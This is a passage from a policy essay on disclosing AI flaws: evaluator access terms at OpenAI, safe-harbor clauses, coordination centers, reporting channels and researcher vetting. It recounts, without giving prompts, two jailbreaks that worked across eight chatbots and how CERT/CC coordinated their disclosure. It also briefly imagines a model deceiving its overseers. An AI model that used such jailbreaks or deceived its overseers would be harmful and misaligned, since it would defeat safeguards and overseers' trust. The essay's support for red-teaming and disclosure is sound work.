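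One clause does amount to a veto, because it bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its overseers, the committee would see the finding in the unredacted report, but the public would not. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased models secret, but they may be its most capable ones, and a finding about them could matter to people outside the company.

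Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

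Critics have focused on how much access assessors have to OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

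That rule could discourage the employees with the most worrying information from coming forward. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. But he is glad that credible groups are doing the work at all.

The most useful idea in these agreements for ordinary flaw research is what Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. A company that removes evidence in private faces no consequences, but it has to think harder about doing so if the evaluator can say publicly that something important is missing. Outside researchers should have the same right to say when they reported a flaw, what the company asked them to leave out,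 and how long the company took to answer.

The redaction rights would be much harder to justify if applied to outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI share trade secrets and unreleased models with embedded evaluators, so they can reasonably insist on checking that a report doesn't reveal them. A researcher with an ordinary account has received nothing in confidence. The company may still need time to fix the flaw, but it has no comparable reason to edit the paper.

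### Wording that separates notice from permission

| How notice can turn into control | Example | Wording that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | OpenAI can decline requests for access from embedded evaluators | Require notice, not approval, for research through ordinary access |
| Silence | The company that never answered Longpre's lab | Treat a missing answer as consent after a set period |
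| Open-ended delay | Anthropic's written notice, which has no deadline | Allow publication a fixed number of days after the report |
| Account suspension | Facebook and the Ad Observatory | Keep the account open unless the company can identify a broken rule |
| Legal threat or court order | Volkswagen, the Boston transit authority and the recording industry | Waive legal claims, including requests for injunctions, against researchers who follow the rules |
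| Changing the system before a test | The Zulu example | Require no notice before testing |

The most important choice is to set a fixed waiting period that starts when the researcher sends the report. A company could write: "You may publish 60 days after reporting a flaw to us, whether or not we have replied or fixed it." If the 60 days started only when the company confirmed the flaw, the company could delay publication by not confirming it. That would be a serious weakness for AI flaws, which staff may try and fail to reproduce.

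A deadline also protects developers. Under a 60-day rule, the MIT students would have had to approach the transit authority in early June to keep their August slot. The authority would have had two months to check their claims and much less reason to rush to court.

Developers should be able to get the deadline extended for flaws like the one in Megamos Crypto, where publication could do serious harm and no quick fix exists. The rules could require the company to give specific reasons for an extension, which would end on a set date. During the extension, the researcher could still announce that a flaw exists and withhold the instructions for exploiting it. Volkswagen's proposal to publish the research without the algorithm would have let car owners learn about the weakness in 2013.

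A second choice is deemed consent, which means treating silence as permission. It is unnecessary where researchers need only give notice, but it would help in the few cases where prior approval makes sense, such as extracting a substantial amount of secret material from a model. If the company had 14 days to object with reasons, it could still stop a reckless project, but it could not block research by failing to reply. For the largest extractions, such as copying a model's final layer, the rule might require proof that the company received the request, because nobody should get permission as a result of an email going to the wrong address.

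If a company alone decides who acted in good faith, all its other promises are undermined, because it can withdraw its safe harbor on the day the deadline expires. H.R. 8283 has a related weakness, because it lets an owner's authorization help determine whether training counts as an attack. A better clause would combine a list of prohibited conduct, like the examples in HackerOne's model statement, with Stanford CRFM's requirement that the company have evidence that a rule was broken.

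Finally, rules should not require notice before testing through ordinary access. Without that requirement, researchers can test the system as users had it, and the developer can still learn about a flaw before the public does. Developers would know less during a test, but the copiers they most want to detect would not have sent notice anyway.

These clauses would not have prevented all four disputes. A waiver from the recording industry would have made the letter to Felten pointless, and a promise to protect accounts would at least have forced Facebook to show that the extension harmed users' privacy. But a promise binds only the company that makes it. If the maker of the Megamos chip had promised not to sue, Volkswagen could still have sued. AI developers could reduce this problem by requiring businesses that build on their models to accept the same disclosure rules, so that a researcher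 who reports a flaw in a shop's chatbot doesn't need a separate promise from the shop.

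## Could a central body or independent reviewer decide instead of the developer?

An outside body could take over two jobs from developers. It could send each flaw report to every company that has to act on it and set a date for publication. It could also decide who may do research, either before a project starts or after a company suspends someone's account. A body that only handles reports can't stop anyone from testing a model, so it has much less power to abuse.

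### One jailbreak and eight chatbots

By March 2025, David Kuzsmar had found a jailbreak that worked, with almost identical wording, on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Jacob Liddle had found another that worked on seven of them. Both reported their findings to CERT/CC, the clearing house at Carnegie Mellon. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes what followed.

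In the same month, Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect many companies. Stanford CRFM only outlines the Center, but Kuzsmar's jailbreak helps show what each step would involve.

The first step is intake, where Kuzsmar would file one standard flaw report instead of eight. *FLARE-AI*, the 2026 reporting system by some of the same researchers, begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to specialized authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Staff would also have to merge duplicates. Security researchers warned the designers of *FLARE-AI* that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could flood the system.

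The Center would then identify who needs the report. Recipients could include developers, suppliers of training data, sites that host models, businesses that build apps on them, and government agencies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organizations subscribe to tags, so that Meta would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3" and a security agency would receive every report about cyberattacks.

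Tags work well when the reporter knows which models have the flaw. If Kuzsmar had tried his jailbreak only on ChatGPT, the tag would have alerted only OpenAI. Someone would have had to try it on the other seven services to find out whether they had the flaw, probably breaking seven more companies' terms. A coordination center would therefore need its own safe harbor. CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, but didn't notify Meta until March 18 or X until April 8.

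The Center could instead warn every developer that might be affected, but this would make a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking the report (an invented figure), the risk of a leak is 15 percent with eight companies and 55 percent with forty.

The 2025 proposal also leaves the Center to set an "appropriate" embargo period for sensitive flaws. CERT/CC published on April 25, 50 days after its first notices but only 17 days after it told X. If every company had received its own 45 days, X's period would have lasted until May 23, and everyone else would have had to wait. A single date seems better for a jailbreak, since users have nothing to install, but it gives a company less time before publication if the Center is slow to find that company.

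The Center would also handle requests for more time, which would be common when many companies are involved. If each of eight companies has an independent 20 percent chance of asking for an extension, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will ask. A center that grants every request would therefore miss most of its own deadlines. Like a developer, it would need to limit extensions by requiring specific reasons and a set end date.

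The final step is publication. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the Center as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and what developers have done about them. CERT/CC's note already does some of this by describing both jailbreaks in general terms, crediting the two researchers and showing when each company was notified. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC published the reply and still listed DeepSeek among the affected services, so the disagreement didn't delay publication.

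The note contains no statement from the other six companies CERT/CC had notified, although CERT/CC wrote in it that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the note which companies fixed the problem. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't show whether CERT/CC notified Microsoft. A center that tracked repairs would have to retest each service after the deadline and publish the results.

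### The channels of 2026

Several bodies accept reports about any company's AI system, but they handle those reports differently. *FLARE-AI* compares them, drawing mostly on forms from 2025.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Shares reports with others? | Route to publication? | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | No | Yes | No | 18–20 |
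| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents | No | Yes | No | 15 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |

CERT/CC is the only one of the six that accepts anonymous reports, shares them and publishes. But it handles only vulnerabilities, so a researcher who finds that a chatbot gives women worse advice than it gives men would have to go elsewhere. Many AI researchers also don't know that it accepts AI reports.

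FLARE-AI is designed to connect these channels without replacing them. A researcher fills in one form and chooses recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system sends each recipient a machine-readable copy. Its designers consulted 49 experts, nine of them from AI developers, and several organizations have committed to receiving reports. The designers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI has no staff to set an embargo or rule on an extension, so a researcher with a jailbreak like Kuzsmar's would still need CERT/CC or have to coordinate the companies alone.

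On July 14, 2026, the US government opened a much larger channel called Gold Eagle, which collects software vulnerabilities from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (now called the Department of War) run it, and that companies take part voluntarily. It uses advanced AI to help find and check vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, so it has no obvious place for reports that a chatbot's safeguards are failing.

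Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified at launch who would run the program day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the program might help organizations decide what to patch first.

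Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but that is an arrangement among companies, so an outside researcher can't use it to find out who has received a report or what they did about it.

### What happens when the center falls behind?

A central body can fall behind, as one recently did in software security. In February 2024, NIST sharply cut back the analysis it adds to entries in its National Vulnerability Database, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. The security company VulnCheck counted 12,720 new entries between February 12 and May 19, and 93 percent of them still had no analysis. NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September, but in November it admitted that this had been too optimistic.

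The backlog delayed analysis but didn't stop publication, because the hundreds of organizations that can assign CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for vulnerabilities, kept doing so. An AI center should likewise separate forwarding reports from checking them. Suppose it receives 100 reports a day and its staff can check 80. After a year of 250 working days, 5,000 reports are waiting. If the center must check each report before forwarding it, developers then wait about three months for a new warning. If it forwards complete reports immediately and checks them later, developers can start work on the first day, though they will have to deal with more mistaken reports.

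The second warning came on April 15, 2025, when MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program, told the program's board that its federal contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, but a program that security teams around the world use every day had depended on one agency's funding decision.

A year later, CISA was still the CVE program's only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). CISA also sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes. An AI center that relied on CERT/CC would therefore share a funder with the CVE program, and a budget cut could affect both. Contributions from AI companies would spread the risk, but no single developer should contribute so much that its departure would threaten the center.

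The workload is growing too. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that forecasters expected about 66,000 new CVE entries that year, or 180 a day, largely because AI tools now find bugs by themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026). In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernizing its vulnerability database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

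These figures are for software bugs, and nobody knows how many AI flaw reports a center would receive. But the same tools could write jailbreak reports just as quickly, and AI flaws take longer to check because a model may fail only once in a hundred tries.

This is a strong argument against making any one channel compulsory. A backlog at the central body is only an inconvenience if researchers can also report to the developer or another coordinator, but they have to wait in the queue if the law protects only those who report to the center. Counting the time to publication from the day of the report would further limit the damage.

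### Spies and thieves

A central body that stores reports of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Mozilla disclosed in September 2015 that someone had broken into the restricted part of its bug tracker and viewed about 185 private bug reports, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 by the time the intruder learned of them. It believed the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users.

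Mozilla was storing reports about its own products, so keeping reports with developers doesn't remove the danger of a break-in. But a shared center would hold reports of flaws in many companies' products, and one break-in could expose them all.

FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally by default. Researchers can create and download a report on their own computers and decide who gets a copy. This protects against theft from a central store but not from the recipients, and it makes coordination harder because someone who manages a 60-day embargo for eight companies has to keep a record of the flaw. A reasonable compromise is to keep the dates and contacts in one system, encrypt the instructions for exploiting the flaw separately, and delete those instructions once they are no longer needed.

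Governments could also exploit the flaws reported to them. China's reporting rules are the clearest example, but there is also an American one. The National Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in 2017. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw then leaked, and criminals and foreign governments used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

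An AI flaw could be just as useful to a spy agency, particularly a flaw that makes someone's AI assistant forward private email. Even Belgium's reporting centre belongs to a government that also has intelligence services. Stanford CRFM's list of recipients puts government agencies ahead of the public. That makes sense for an agency that uses the affected model or has to help with the repair, but other agencies could wait until publication. The central body could also tell the researcher which people and organizations have received the report, so that an agency couldn't get it without the researcher knowing.

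### Could universities hand out the keys?

None of these channels would reopen a suspended account. To address this, Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies let trusted organizations authorize researchers. A developer would issue access keys to a university, the university would decide which of its researchers could use them, and the developer could trace any misuse to the university's keys.

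If the researcher with the forty languages used such a key, the developer would know which university to call when a filter flagged ten thousand similar prompts. The university could compare the prompts with the research plan and either vouch for the project or stop it. The developer would get a quick answer, and the researcher wouldn't have to justify the project to the company whose safeguards were failing.

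Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that already shares AI companies' resources with researchers. It would help choose the partners that select researchers in the company's place, which might include international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. Companies could still decide which partners to accept, and Longpre and colleagues admit that the idea has severe limitations if companies accept only a few or leave out their critics.

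The arrangement also gives universities a reason to reject controversial studies. A university gains little if such a study goes well, but hundreds of its people may lose access if a student copies the model. To reduce this risk, developers could give each project its own key and suspend only the project that broke the rules. It would also help to have a written rule requiring universities to explain refusals, and a second organization where researchers could apply.

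Letting an independent body choose researchers doesn't guarantee them good access. In 2018, Facebook agreed to let Social Science One, an academic commission, select the researchers who would study its data, but Facebook still supplied the data. It didn't release the main dataset until February 2020, and in 2021 researchers learned that an error had left out about half of Facebook's American users.

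Chatbot testers are better off in this respect because they can use the same product as any customer. They should keep that right so they can check whether research keys give access to the same model that customers use.

### Vetting by a regulator

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator in the country where a platform is based, rather than the company, decides which researchers qualify for the platform's data. Researchers apply for data about risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. The article covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

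Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would create significant risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

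An AI developer could often use the trade secrets ground, but it couldn't reject a researcher for being a critic. It also couldn't block an application by ignoring it, as one company did with an email from Longpre's lab.

Leaving the decision to a regulator can delay research. The detailed rules, which took effect on October 29, 2025, give the regulator up to 80 working days to decide. If there is a dispute over the data, a researcher could wait nearly five months, and by then an AI developer might have replaced the model. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles a large share of the requests. An application filed on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, so there has been little time to learn how often regulators approve projects or how long platforms take to comply.

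Enforcement can also be slow. Article 40 also requires platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly available data without this vetting by a regulator. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025, after two years, which is longer than many research grants last. The €120 million fine was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

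Article 40 gives researchers data but not permission to jailbreak a chatbot, so it isn't a safe harbor for flaw research. It covers a chatbot only if the service falls within one of the designated categories. Its vetting would also exclude Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, unless a research organization took him on.

### Appeals after a suspension

| Arrangement | Who decides, and when | What the company still controls | Who has trouble getting in |
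|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated keys | A university or nonprofit, before testing | Which organizations receive keys | People without an institution |
| Article 40 | A national regulator, before access | Limited objections to the data requested | Anyone outside a research organization |
| Independent appeal | An outside reviewer, after suspension | The account, until the decision | People who can't prove what they were doing |

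An appeal is fairer to independent researchers because nobody has to qualify in advance. Longpre and colleagues offer it as the alternative for companies that won't share control over access. They want the criteria and outcomes to be public so that if a company keeps suspending its critics, other researchers can notice and put pressure on it.

AI researchers have tried outside judges on a smaller question. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants had to support their reports of flaws in a language model with statistics, and an independent panel handled disputes. Everyone had accepted the event's rules, so this doesn't show that a company would obey a panel that ordered it to reopen an account.

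The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model for that too. Under Article 21, users of social media platforms can appeal a suspension to a certified outside body, usually for no more than a small fee, but the body's decision isn't binding. A developer could make the appeal much stronger by promising in its terms to accept the reviewer's decision.

A reviewer would need the company's logs and the researcher's plan, and both contain secrets. The reviewer could read them in confidence and publish only the decision and the reasons for it. Researchers should be able to stay anonymous to the public, but the reviewer has to know whose account is in dispute.

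The weakness of this approach is that a researcher who wins an appeal may still lose a month of work under the 30-day limit that Longpre and colleagues suggest. The company could restore limited access in the meantime, say 1,000 prompts a day. Someone copying the model could then collect 30,000 answers before losing the appeal, a small fraction of the 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign. But 30,000 may be too many if the suspected target is encrypted reasoning, so the company should be able to keep that kind of access closed.

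### When one company warns the others

Appealing to one company may not be enough if its competitors have also heard that the researcher is a suspect. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee, that would let companies share information about AI security risks without violating antitrust law. Those risks include automated querying meant to distill a model, if it either benefits China or another listed country or creates a substantial risk of certain serious harms, such as weapons development.

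The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* summarizes a bipartisan bill with the same aim. Its supporters include Google and ACT, the app developers' association that opposed the 2024 copyright exemption. They have a good argument, since Anthropic found its copiers by linking accounts, and a network that uses five companies' models may be visible only if the companies share information.

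Under the amendment, a company must act in good faith and almost exclusively for security, and it must prove that it did if someone sues. It must also have internal controls against other uses of the information. The exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts.

It offers nothing to a person whom one company has wrongly flagged. Suppose a developer mistakes the forty-language study for a Chinese copying campaign and sends the researcher's name and payment details to four competitors. If the mistake was honest, it could still qualify as good faith. If each competitor reviews the warning and separately decides to close the researcher's account, that may not count as a boycott. The researcher might never learn why all five companies closed the accounts.

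Sharing flags between companies can make an ordinary error rate much more harmful. If five companies each wrongly flag 2 percent of research accounts, and their mistakes are independent, only about three researchers in a billion lose access to all five. If each company also suspends anyone another has flagged, almost 10 percent do. In practice, the same unusual prompts would set off several companies' filters, so the first number is far too low, but automatic sharing would still cause a researcher wrongly flagged by one company to lose access to all of them.

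The amendment also has a separate exemption for companies that agree to delay or limit the release, use, testing or evaluation of AI in order to reduce a security risk. They would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission first. Read broadly, this exemption might cover a joint restriction on certain kinds of outside testing, and the explicit bar on boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive. But the public couldn't obtain the notices through a freedom of information request, so researchers might not know there was an agreement to complain about.

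Existing laws offer some fixes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, from which the amendment borrows two definitions, requires companies, before they share a warning, to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. American credit reporting law requires lenders to tell people when a report counted against them, and gives them a way to dispute errors. An AI bill could require companies to share technical clues such as proxy addresses before names. It could also require companies that receive a warning to check it before suspending anyone, and to tell the user which company sent it. If the user won an appeal, the company that sent the warning would have to send a correction to everyone it had warned.
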